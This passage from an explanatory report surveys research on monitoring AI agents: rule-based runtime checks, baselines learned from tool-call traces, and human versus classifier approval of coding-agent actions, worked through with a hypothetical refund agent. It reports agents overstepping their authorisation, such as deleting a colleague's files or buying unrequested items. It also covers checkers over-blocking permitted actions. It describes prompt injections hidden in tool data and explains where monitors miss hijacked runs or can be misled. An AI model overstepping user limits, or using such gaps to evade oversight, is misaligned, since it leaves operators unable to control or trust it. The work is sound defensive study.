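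These results are also flattering because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. He and colleagues tried AgentSpec on the retail and airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, using four models. On the 114 retail tasks, total violations across the four models fell from 71 to 52. But every model also completed fewer tasks without a violation. The share for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 46.5 to 37.7 per cent. AgentSpec did better on the 50 airline tasks, where violations fell from 93 to 50 and three of the four models completed more tasks without a violation. Each model tried each task only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

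The remaining violations may occur partly because AgentSpec's rules mostly concern the current step. *AgentLTL* (2026) makes this criticism of several such systems. AgentSpec lets programmers write checks that cover the whole run so far, but they have to write the code that tracks earlier steps themselves.

When a monitor blocks a call, the agent also has to decide what to do instead. In Soteria, the agent first writes a plan, and a theorem prover checks it against the rules before the agent uses any tool. If the monitor later blocks a call, the agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan. With this help, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4 per cent of the retail tasks without a violation, at $0.64 per task instead of $0.37. Soteria had no violations with any model, but this was close to guaranteed, because the monitor blocks any call that breaks the formulas the researchers used for scoring.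 The increase in completed tasks is much better evidence. Writing and checking the 33 retail formulas took a few hours.

### Turning text into facts

The refund rule uses an amount and a tool name, which the trace records exactly. The complaints rule is harder to apply because someone has to decide which messages are complaints.

Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label each step with simple facts and an ordinary program to apply the temporal rule to those labels. After each step, the program rewrites the rule so that it contains only what the agent still has to do. For example, "pick the item up and later put it down" becomes "put it down" once the agent has picked it up.

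They compared this method with language models that judged whole traces, using simulated truck deliveries (27 rules), a cooking game (4 rules) and a science game (5 rules). Over 40 runs per method, even small models that only did the labelling beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving the judges correct labels didn't reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble keeping track of events over time. In a separate test on invented sequences, smaller models began to fail when two relevant events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models could apply a simple rule at up to 1,000 steps but also got worse when the rule was complicated. The audit used models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer ones may well do better, but there is still little reason to use a language model for something a state machine does perfectly.

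The labels are less reliable. The models labelled 98 to 99 per cent of facts correctly in the science game, but only 77 to 79 per cent in the truck deliveries. If the retailer's labeller checked each run for a complaint and was right 98 per cent of the time, it would make 200 mistakes a day. Some would start a countdown when there was no complaint, and others would fail to start one when there was.

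Sometimes the trace does not contain the fact a rule is meant to check. Kekatos and colleagues took recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, and checked them against five rules that require approval before a risky action. The rules flagged 70 per cent of successful attacks but also 29 per cent of the 123 harmless runs. None of the runs contained an approval, because AgentDojo gives the user no chance to reply after the first message. The rules therefore flagged every risky action, and a list of forbidden tool names would have flagged the same ones. The researchers also had to correct their word matching, because "ack", which they had included as a sign of approval, matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack.

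A rule that used more of the trace did better. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it flagged only transfers to payees who had not appeared in earlier account records. This reduced flagged harmless runs from 11 to 6 out of 25, though the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79 to 70 per cent. The retailer's card rule is similar and should benefit too, but the retailer's approval rule will work only if the trace records each approval as a separate event with an order number, an amount and a time.

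### Stepping in before the violation

Blocking the forbidden call can come too late. The refund agent may already have promised the customer the money, and a car cannot avoid a collision by braking at the moment of impact. A predictive monitor estimates the chance that the current state will lead to a violation and steps in when that chance is too high.

The estimate can come from counting what happened in past traces. Say that the agent has faced a claim of more than €200 without an approval 200 times. It asked a supervisor in 150 cases, tried to pay at once in 10, and told the customer to wait in 40, after which the customer objected. Of those 40 cases, the agent then asked a supervisor in 24 and tried to pay in 16. Once the customer has objected, the estimated chance of a violation is 16 ÷ 40, or 40 per cent. Before that, it is:

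10 ÷ 200 + (40 ÷ 200) × 40% = 5% + 8% = 13%

If the retailer's threshold is 20 per cent, the monitor does nothing at first and steps in when the customer objects.

ProbGuard, originally called Pro2Guard, builds Markov chains from yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. A Markov chain assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on household tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 past traces for each task. ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

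| Response | Steps in when the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the run makes the agent safe mainly by preventing it from doing much. Warnings look considerably better, because the agent completed about as many tasks as under the most lenient stopping rule and had half as many unsafe outcomes. Calculating a probability took 430 milliseconds per decision, but looking it up in a precomputed table took less than 50.

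In the driving tests, ProbGuard warned of a violation up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but only with a 70 per cent threshold, at which it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With a 30 per cent threshold, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead.

Prediction suits the retailer's problem less well. Wang and Wei calculate that household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 traces for 95 per cent confidence that an estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true value. The retailer collects 10,000 traces a day, but only five runs in 10,000 are harmful. That level of accuracy is therefore of little use, because a model that always estimated the risk as zero would meet it at the start of a run.

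Alamdari and colleagues predict violations without needing past traces. At each step, they have the model generate several possible continuations, each three steps long, and count how many break a rule. If too many do, the monitor can generate five alternative actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, remind the agent of the rule it is about to break, or hand the next step to a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

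They ran each method 40 times in each environment, with 15 rules for the truck deliveries and eight for the science game. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of the three options reduced violations, with no significant loss in task performance. They show the sizes of these effects only in charts. The method is likely to need a lot of computation, since five continuations of three steps each would mean 15 extra model calls before every action.

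### Harm that breaks no rule

All of these methods work only if someone has thought of the rule. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their five approval rules on 483 recorded attacks from another collection, STAC. In 136 of them, no rule covered the harmful step, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. In a third collection, where the harm was often in what the agent wrote, the rules flagged 24 per cent of unsafe records and 16 per cent of safe ones. Rules can also contain the operator's mistakes, such as the 60-day limit in the faulty policy text.

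A language model can help write the rules. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, descriptions of the risks and a few examples. The rules it wrote caught 87 per cent of risky code, compared with 91 per cent for the researchers' own rules, though the two figures were counted slightly differently. But some of o1's rules covered only the files named in the examples, and one banned the household robot from pouring liquids, even to water a plant. A current model would probably write better rules, but someone would still have to tell it which risks matter.

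People can also work around a rule once they know it. A dishonest customer who wants €600 could make four claims of €150, and the approval rule would allow all four because each payment is below €200. Checking the total within each run would not catch this if the customer made each claim in a new conversation.

The monitor needs to keep a record for each customer across runs. A rule could then require approval whenever a new refund would bring the customer's total for the past 30 days above €200. The first €150 refund would go through, but the monitor would block the second because the total would be €300. Basic temporal logic can't express this rule directly because it can't add up amounts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, recommends a logic or programming language with built-in arithmetic for such cases. A rule that counts refunds is simpler, but one that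 required approval for the third refund in 30 days would let the customer receive €300 without approval.

At 10,000 refunds a day, a 30-day record of the totals has 300,000 entries, which is small for a database. But simultaneous runs now depend on each other. If the program reads a total of zero for two conversations at once, it will allow both refunds, so it has to reserve each amount before the payment and release it if the payment fails. Every refund then has to wait for the shared record, and if that record is unavailable, the retailer must either stop all refunds or let them through unchecked.

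The larger burden falls on honest customers. Someone who returns two €120 coats now needs a supervisor's approval. If 3 per cent of refunds exceed the limit only because of earlier ones, supervisors have to approve 300 more refunds a day, which takes five hours at a minute each. The retailer also has to keep a history of every customer's refunds, which it might otherwise have no reason to give the monitor. And a thief with four accounts can still collect €600. Adding up refunds by delivery address would catch the thief if all four accounts used the same one, but would also treat everyone in a student residence as a single customer.

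## Experiments on learning an agent's normal behaviour

A baseline learned from past runs can flag a harmful run that no rule covers, as long as the run looks unusual. The method comes from computer security. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues wanted a computer to recognise foreign activity much as the immune system recognises foreign cells. They looked for a program's normal pattern in its system calls, which are requests to the operating system for actions such as opening or reading a file.

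The researchers sent 112 varied messages through the mail program sendmail, which made over 1.5 million system calls. They built a profile of normal behaviour by recording which calls followed which within a window of six. The profile needed only about 1,500 entries, and hardly any new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. When they ran three known attacks on sendmail, between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent of the pairs of calls were missing from the profile, compared with essentially none in ordinary use. A forwarding loop, a fault in which two accounts keep sending each other the same message, reached 1.8 per cent, which was higher than the lowest figure for an attack.

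The profile leaves out each call's arguments and timing. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who uses somebody else's account. The headphone thief is an example, since the thief's run made the same tool calls as the kettle run.

### A baseline for the refund agent

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji simplified the method in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998). They stored every sequence of ten system calls that occurred in normal runs, then counted how many positions in a new sequence differed from the closest stored one. For an agent, tool calls can replace system calls. Refund runs are short, so sequences of three are enough here. The kettle run contains two: "look up order, check policy, issue refund" and "check policy, issue refund, notify customer".

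| New run | Sequence | Positions that differ from the closest stored sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft | Look up order, export customer list, send email | 2 |
| First partial refund | Look up order, check policy, issue partial refund | 1 |
| First partial refund | Check policy, issue partial refund, notify customer | 1 |
| Headphone refund | Same two sequences as the kettle | 0 |

A monitor that flags every unseen sequence catches the data theft, but it also flags the first legitimate use of the new partial-refund tool. An alarm threshold of two differences would separate the two cases, but only by chance. If the agent looked up the order, checked the policy, exported the list and stopped, its only sequence would differ in one position, and the threshold would miss the theft. The count treats tool names as arbitrary symbols, so replacing a refund with an export counts as one difference,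 the same as replacing it with a partial refund.

To notice the headphone refund, the retailer needs features other than the order of calls.

| Feature | Normal refund run | What an unusual value might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and their order | Policy check before refund | A skipped check, or a customer-list export |
| Arguments | Card that paid for the order | The headphone refund |
| Destination | Email address on the account | A message to a stranger |
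| Duration and cost | Four calls in about ten seconds | An agent stuck in a loop |

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much the contents of tool calls help to detect attacks, using about 4,400 recorded sessions with and without attacks. Detectors were scored by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random attacked session above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. A detector trained on tool names, response lengths and a code number for the arguments scored 0.64, while one trained on the text of arguments and responses scored 0.92. Chan's privacy measure of logging calls without their contents would therefore lose most of the signal.

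Even with the full text, the detector caught only 37 per cent of the 57 test sessions in which the attacker changed only a tool's inputs. Changing one value, such as a card number, barely alters a numerical summary of the text. The retailer should therefore add a separate yes-or-no feature for whether the card is the one used for the purchase.

Each type of task also needs its own baseline. If the same agent sends marketing emails, it may normally export the customer list and email it, so a baseline pooled across tasks would also treat that as normal in a refund run. The retailer should take the task type from something outside the agent, such as the form the customer filled in, because a hijacked agent could label its refund run as marketing.

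Zavrak found that using the same tasks in training and testing can also inflate a detector's score. Doing so raised the AUROC without text from 0.64 to 0.90, apparently because the detector had learned which tools each task uses. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports no clear drop in performance on new tasks, but in its data all the tasks in a field shared one set of tools.

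The operator next collects a clean period, a stretch of runs that they believe to be free of misconduct. Hofmeyr and colleagues traced 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over two weeks. A profile built from 700 jobs gave about one false alarm per 100 jobs, and doubling the clean period to 1,400 jobs halved that rate. They had set the threshold as high as they could while still catching the one attack they tested, so these rates are about the lowest the method could achieve. Some of the false alarms were still useful, such as one from a job so large that the print program ran out of disk space for its log.

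The retailer collects 10,000 runs a day, so the length of its clean period depends mostly on rare requests. Suppose 50 kinds of legitimate request each occur once in 5,000 runs. A clean period of one day will miss about seven of them, and these will cause about 14 false alarms a day until someone adds them to the baseline. A week will almost certainly include all 50, but not the unusual returns that follow Christmas.

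### Profiles built from tool calls alone

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) divides detectors into those that use explicit signals, such as the order of calls, and those that judge a run in light of its task. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines both approaches. The system reads only the log of tool calls, with their inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need the agent's prompt or reasoning text.

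TraceAegis learns from normal traces which tools are used early, which are used late and which can be used in either order, then uses this to split long runs into short units. For example, if a clinic's agent sends a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order, the system splits the run into one unit per department. A language model then summarises when each unit normally occurs, for instance that knee or arm pain precedes a referral to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unseen unit, or if the language model finds that the circumstances don't fit the summary.

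The researchers built two agents, one for the clinic and one for a car manufacturer's purchasing requests, and generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. Half of the abnormal traces contained an unseen, malicious sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as back pain followed by a referral to psychiatry.

They report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are true, with recall, the share of abnormal runs that the monitor catches:

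F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect monitor scores 1. If half of the test runs are abnormal, a monitor that flags every run has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 0.67.

| Agent | Best model | F1, model alone | F1, model with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.648 | 0.936 |

The profile helped most with familiar sequences. In the purchasing test, GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of the 150 runs with wrong content on its own and 130 with TraceAegis. Dividing runs into units mattered more than summarising the conditions. Without the units, the F1 score in the clinic test fell to 0.76 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.50 with GPT-OSS-120B.

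The clinic result implies 10 false alarms in 300 normal runs, a rate of 3.3 per cent. At the retailer, with 5 harmful runs in 10,000, the same monitor would raise about 333 false alarms a day and fewer than five true ones, and its F1 would drop from 0.965 to 0.03.

TraceAegis might also miss the headphone refund. It instructs its language model to accept a set of conditions if at least one item resembles the expected ones, so a refund for the right order and amount but to the wrong card could well pass.

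Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while the company's staff attacked the agent. The system detected 132 of 140 runs with a manipulated path. This is better evidence that it works on an agent in production, but the researchers give no false-alarm rate for this test.

### A small network against slower judges

A blocking monitor also has to be fast. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 good runs from two public collections. The network learned to match each task with its own steps and to reconstruct a sequence of steps from a short numerical summary. A run looks anomalous if its steps fit the task badly or the network reconstructs them poorly.

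For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into good runs that the network had not seen, producing 836 anomalies. In one, an agent changing a customer's phone contract also searches for new applications to download. The test on these anomalies and 1,000 good runs gave the following results.

| Monitor | F1 | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 (0.88 and 0.94 on the two collections) | 32 ms |
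| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.95 | 603 ms |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.92 | 735 ms |
| DeepSeek V3.2 as judge | 0.85 | 557 ms |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.81 | 892 ms |

The best judge was somewhat more accurate than the small network but almost 19 times slower. Checking all four of the refund agent's calls would add 2.4 seconds to a ten-second run with the judge and 0.13 seconds with the network. Customers would probably tolerate either delay. False alarms are a bigger problem, since the network's scores imply that it would wrongly flag roughly 50 in 1,000 good runs, or 500 a day for the retailer.

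Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps of a run did much worse, with F1 scores of at most 0.69, because the average hides one bad step among several good ones. Trajectory Guard has a milder form of the same weakness. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of more than ten.

Advani also tested the network on anomalies from two other collections. It flagged 86 per cent of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92 per cent of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. But neither collection contained any normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent.

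### Finding the faulty step

An alarm is more useful if it identifies the step where the agent went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced training data for this by changing one step in a correct trace and having a language model write a continuation consistent with the change, so they knew where each fault began. The resulting dataset has 63,484 traces, half of them normal, from 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and household robotics.

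There were three types of fault. In some runs, the agent failed at its task because of bad reasoning or a wrong action. In others, it finished the task but wasted steps, like a robot that cleans the same object twice. In the rest, it kept going even though the task was impossible or already complete. People who checked 500 of the damaged traces agreed with the labelled type of fault in 96.2 per cent of cases and with its labelled location in 94.5 per cent.

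The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on these traces. The first column of scores below averages the F1 scores for normal and faulty runs. An answer counted as a correct location only if it named the right step and roughly matched the description of the error.

| Model | F1, per cent | Correct location, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, untrained | 64.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 70.4 | 5.5 |
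| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 67.9 | 5.8 |
| TrajAD (trained Qwen3-4B) | 81.8 | 53.8 |

Training clearly helped these models, especially at locating faults, but they are all small, and a frontier model might do this well without training. More data did not always help. A version trained on 50,000 traces located 61.0 per cent of faults, more than the version trained on the full set.

TrajAD is not a baseline in the strict sense, because it learns from examples of faults and covers many agents at once. It is meant to let an agent return to the step before the fault and try again. The refund agent could do this after a bad policy lookup, but not after it has sent the money.

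### What artificial anomalies can show

When researchers manufacture anomalies, they know which faults are present, so they can compare monitors on the same faults and measure a miss rate for each kind. These tests don't measure how often real agents fail in these ways, and Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity when one language model invents the faults that another has to find.

A detector may even learn to recognise how the data were produced. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple word-counting detector on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial traces, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999. It relied partly on the token "2026", which appeared in 74 per cent of harmless training traces but in under 5 per cent of attacked ones. The same detector scored 0.52, close to chance, on recorded runs from AgentDojo. AgentDojo also contains such clues, since a rule that looked for five fixed phrases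 from its attacks reached 0.998.

In the eleven evaluations they audited, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the mixed test sets. In their own test, where 2 per cent of runs were attacks, a detector with a fairly good AUROC of 0.88 raised 12 false alarms for every true one. Harm at the retailer is 40 times rarer than attacks were in that test.

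The false-alarm rate also depended on which harmless runs were tested. This detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 per cent of those that resembled attacks. The retailer's test set should therefore include runs with honest customers who have closed a card.

Real traces can supply more realistic tests. *TraceDance* (2026) describes a system that searches deployment traces for a chosen kind of bad behaviour with a simple program, has a language model confirm the matches, and turns them into test cases for other models. On average, models passed 67.9 per cent of the cases that required a well-formed tool call, but only 8.1 per cent of those that required checking before acting. The cases come from situations where an agent had already gone wrong, so the results don't show how often agents fail in ordinary work. But they suggest that a baseline should record, for example,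 whether an agent checked the policy before issuing a refund.

### Misconduct in the clean period

If a profile records only whether a sequence has ever occurred, one bad run during the supposedly clean period causes any sequence in that run to be treated as normal from then on. Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out the attack they were testing during that period, because it needed 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the system never handled more than 200 a day. For unknown attacks, they suggested either watching the system closely during the clean period or collecting normal runs in isolation. Attackers can't reach an isolated program, but the runs collected there will miss some normal behaviour.

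TraceAegis has a similar weakness. Its record of which tools can follow each other only grows, so later traces cannot remove a bad entry. It does instruct the language model to drop outliers when summarising conditions, which might exclude a single theft but also a rare illness. All three experiments trained on runs that the researchers had generated as normal, selected or checked, so they don't measure how much damage bad runs in a supposedly clean period would do.

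The retailer could require a sequence to occur in at least ten runs before accepting it. That would exclude a single data theft. But five fraudulent refunds a day add up to 70 in two weeks, so the rule would accept the frauds and exclude some rare legitimate requests.

Having a person read the profile may be a better safeguard. Hofmeyr and colleagues condensed 1.5 million system calls into 1,318 sequences, and an agent with a few tools should need far fewer. "Export customer list, send email" would stand out in such a list. So would a line showing that one refund in 100 goes to a different card, which the policy forbids.

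### New tools and other agents

Forrest and colleagues did not allow for changes in normal behaviour, but an operator may change its agent's model, prompt or tools every few weeks. Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding the names of familiar ones from their detectors. Hiding all the names raised one detector's false-alarm rate from 19 to 66 per cent, and that of a neural network that read the sequence of calls from 4.5 to 74 per cent. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept the network's false-alarm rate between 5 and 7 per cent.

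Moving a detector to a new field, such as from email to banking, was harder. One detector still ranked attacked runs well above harmless ones, but its old threshold raised too many false alarms in three fields and missed many more attacks in the other two. Resetting the thresholds with 200 unlabelled runs helped only partly. A simple detector still flagged 22 to 31 per cent of harmless runs, and the neural network now caught only 12 to 27 per cent of attacks.

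The retailer can prepare for its partial-refund tool by sending made-up customers through it before launch, as Forrest's group did with its 112 messages, and adding the resulting sequences to the baseline. It can then send a tenth of all requests to the new version and the rest to the old version, which keeps the old baseline. Collecting 10,000 runs of the new version would take ten days. Each trace has to record which model, prompt and tools produced it, or the two baselines will get mixed up. Before the full switch, a person should read the list of sequences that occur only in the new version.

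A new model or prompt needs the same treatment even if the tools don't change. Without it, Dubey's monitor flagged three-quarters of healthy runs after a change of model.

The retailer probably can't use another company's baseline. Hofmeyr and colleagues profiled the same print program at two universities and found only 141 sequences in common, which was 40 per cent of one profile and 29 per cent of the other. The method still worked at both sites, and the two profiles detected the same attack almost identically.

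Trained detectors have a mixed record outside their training data. None of those that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. TrajAD did better. When trained without household robotics data, it detected faults in that field almost as well as a version trained on all five fields, with an F1 of 83.1 compared with 83.8 per cent, but the share it located correctly fell from 52.5 to 38.3 per cent.

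A language model that judges each action against the user's request needs no baseline, and it seems to transfer better. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for this purpose, with Claude Sonnet 5.5. It caught 87 to 88 per cent of successful attacks in both collections, but it also flagged 4 per cent of harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31 per cent in AgentDrift, where many of the harmless runs resembled attacks. The retailer would have to test it on its own honest customers to learn which rate is closer to its own.

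## Experiments comparing human and automated review of actions

A blocking monitor can be a person or a second language model. When it is a person, the agent pauses before a risky step and shows a prompt, such as the command it is about to run, and the person clicks "approve" or "deny". When it is a language model, known as an action classifier, it checks each proposed tool call and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Most experiments comparing the two involve coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer, often with access to passwords and live databases.

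### The path of a tool call

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the classifier in the company's coding agent. A proposed action takes this path:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, pass at once. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. The system ignores rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also pass, because the programmer can review them later in the version history.
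3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers only "block" or "allow" and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter answers "block", the same model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides.
5. If the answer is still "block", the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the refusal.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the run ends.

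The second stage is meant to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second stage can only release actions that the filter blocked, so it also lets more harmful ones through. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, it raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate for the two stages could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user.

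Even if only 0.4 per cent of tool calls are wrongly blocked, a task with 200 calls has a 55 per cent chance of at least one wrong block. This is why a block first goes back to the agent instead of ending the run.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, and removes tool results because attackers can hide instructions in them. As a result, when the agent tries to cancel a job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

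This design would probably let the headphone refund through. It treats the user's messages as evidence of what is authorised, but here the user is the thief, who asked for the refund to go to card 9032. The classifier never receives tool results, including the order lookup showing that the purchase was made with card 2286. To prevent this, the retailer would have to give the classifier its refund policy and the lookup results, and make clear that a customer's message is a request, not an authorisation.

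OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a closed-off area with no network access, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and asked a person in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. The reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its task, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

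The company Cursor uses a small model to decide whether to block an agent's actions. The model can open files before deciding, since a command like `python script.py` may be harmless or destructive depending on the script. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe testing it on 6,122 labelled actions from staff sessions and on invented dangerous cases. They also ran the same cases repeatedly and treated changing verdicts as a sign of unclear instructions. In use, the model blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and about 7 per cent of chats include at least one interruption. These figures show how often the model interrupts users, but Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate, so it is unclear how much harm it prevents.

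### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct comparison between people and the classifier. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

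The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

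The classifier was right in 99 per cent of the 806 cases where only one of the two was correct, a gap too large to be due to chance.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. Together, tester and classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands that the classifier missed at their overall rate, they would have stopped about 16 of them. They caught six, so these commands were apparently harder for people too, which is another example of shared errors.

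Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts before seeing it may have been hastier to begin with. Fatigue also explains only part of the failures, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early in a session.

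The testers did not own the code and had nothing to lose. An engineer might well read a command that would delete their own company's database more carefully than the testers did. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which suits a classifier with a list of dangerous things to block. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result a week before making the classifier the default for many customers. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) nonetheless accepted the main point, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but he pointed out that 11 per cent of the commands still got through. He also wanted independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting hidden instructions.

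Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after Anthropic improved it, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This figure combines cases Apollo had shared with Anthropic and cases it had kept back. Apollo designed the cases to be difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary work could be quite different.

The experiment is good evidence that a classifier beats a person who clicks through prompts without reading them, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with a person who does read them. Anthropic itself wrote in March that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve every action by hand.

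### Limits that only the user knows

The best argument for asking a person to approve an agent's actions is that the person knows things nobody has written down. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much this knowledge matters. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous maintenance tasks and recorded which actions each agent's permission checker allowed.

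In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposes to delete some that belong to a colleague, and the checker approves. Under the answer key, only the user's own files may be deleted, but the user never said so.

On these tasks, the three checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions that the answer key marked as forbidden. They blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones, so there was no clear sign that they could tell the two apart. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result.

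Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, and submitted the same actions again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

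The figures for Claude Code are based on only 24 forbidden actions, and three rounds of checks on the original requests gave 10, 13 and 16 misses. But the improvement is large for all three products, and both kinds of error fell, which moving a threshold cannot achieve.

Using a stronger model as the checker did not help in the same way. Codex and Qwen Code missed at least as many forbidden actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell to one in 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134 with the stronger model, up from 23.

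Some errors remained even with the limits stated. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. In a separate test of several models, checkers without access to tool results missed 60 per cent of forbidden job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number, while checkers with access missed 4 per cent. An operator that hides tool results from its classifier to keep out hidden instructions therefore risks missing more violations of this kind.

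Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. These statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy programmer's would not always be. Still, the experiment suggests that a person's knowledge of context is more useful in one sentence at the start than in answers to many prompts.

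### What people approve when asked

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day. The session took about 11 minutes on average. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

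Participants in one group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

| Design | Prompts per person | Excess actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
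| Model passes some, person decides on the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

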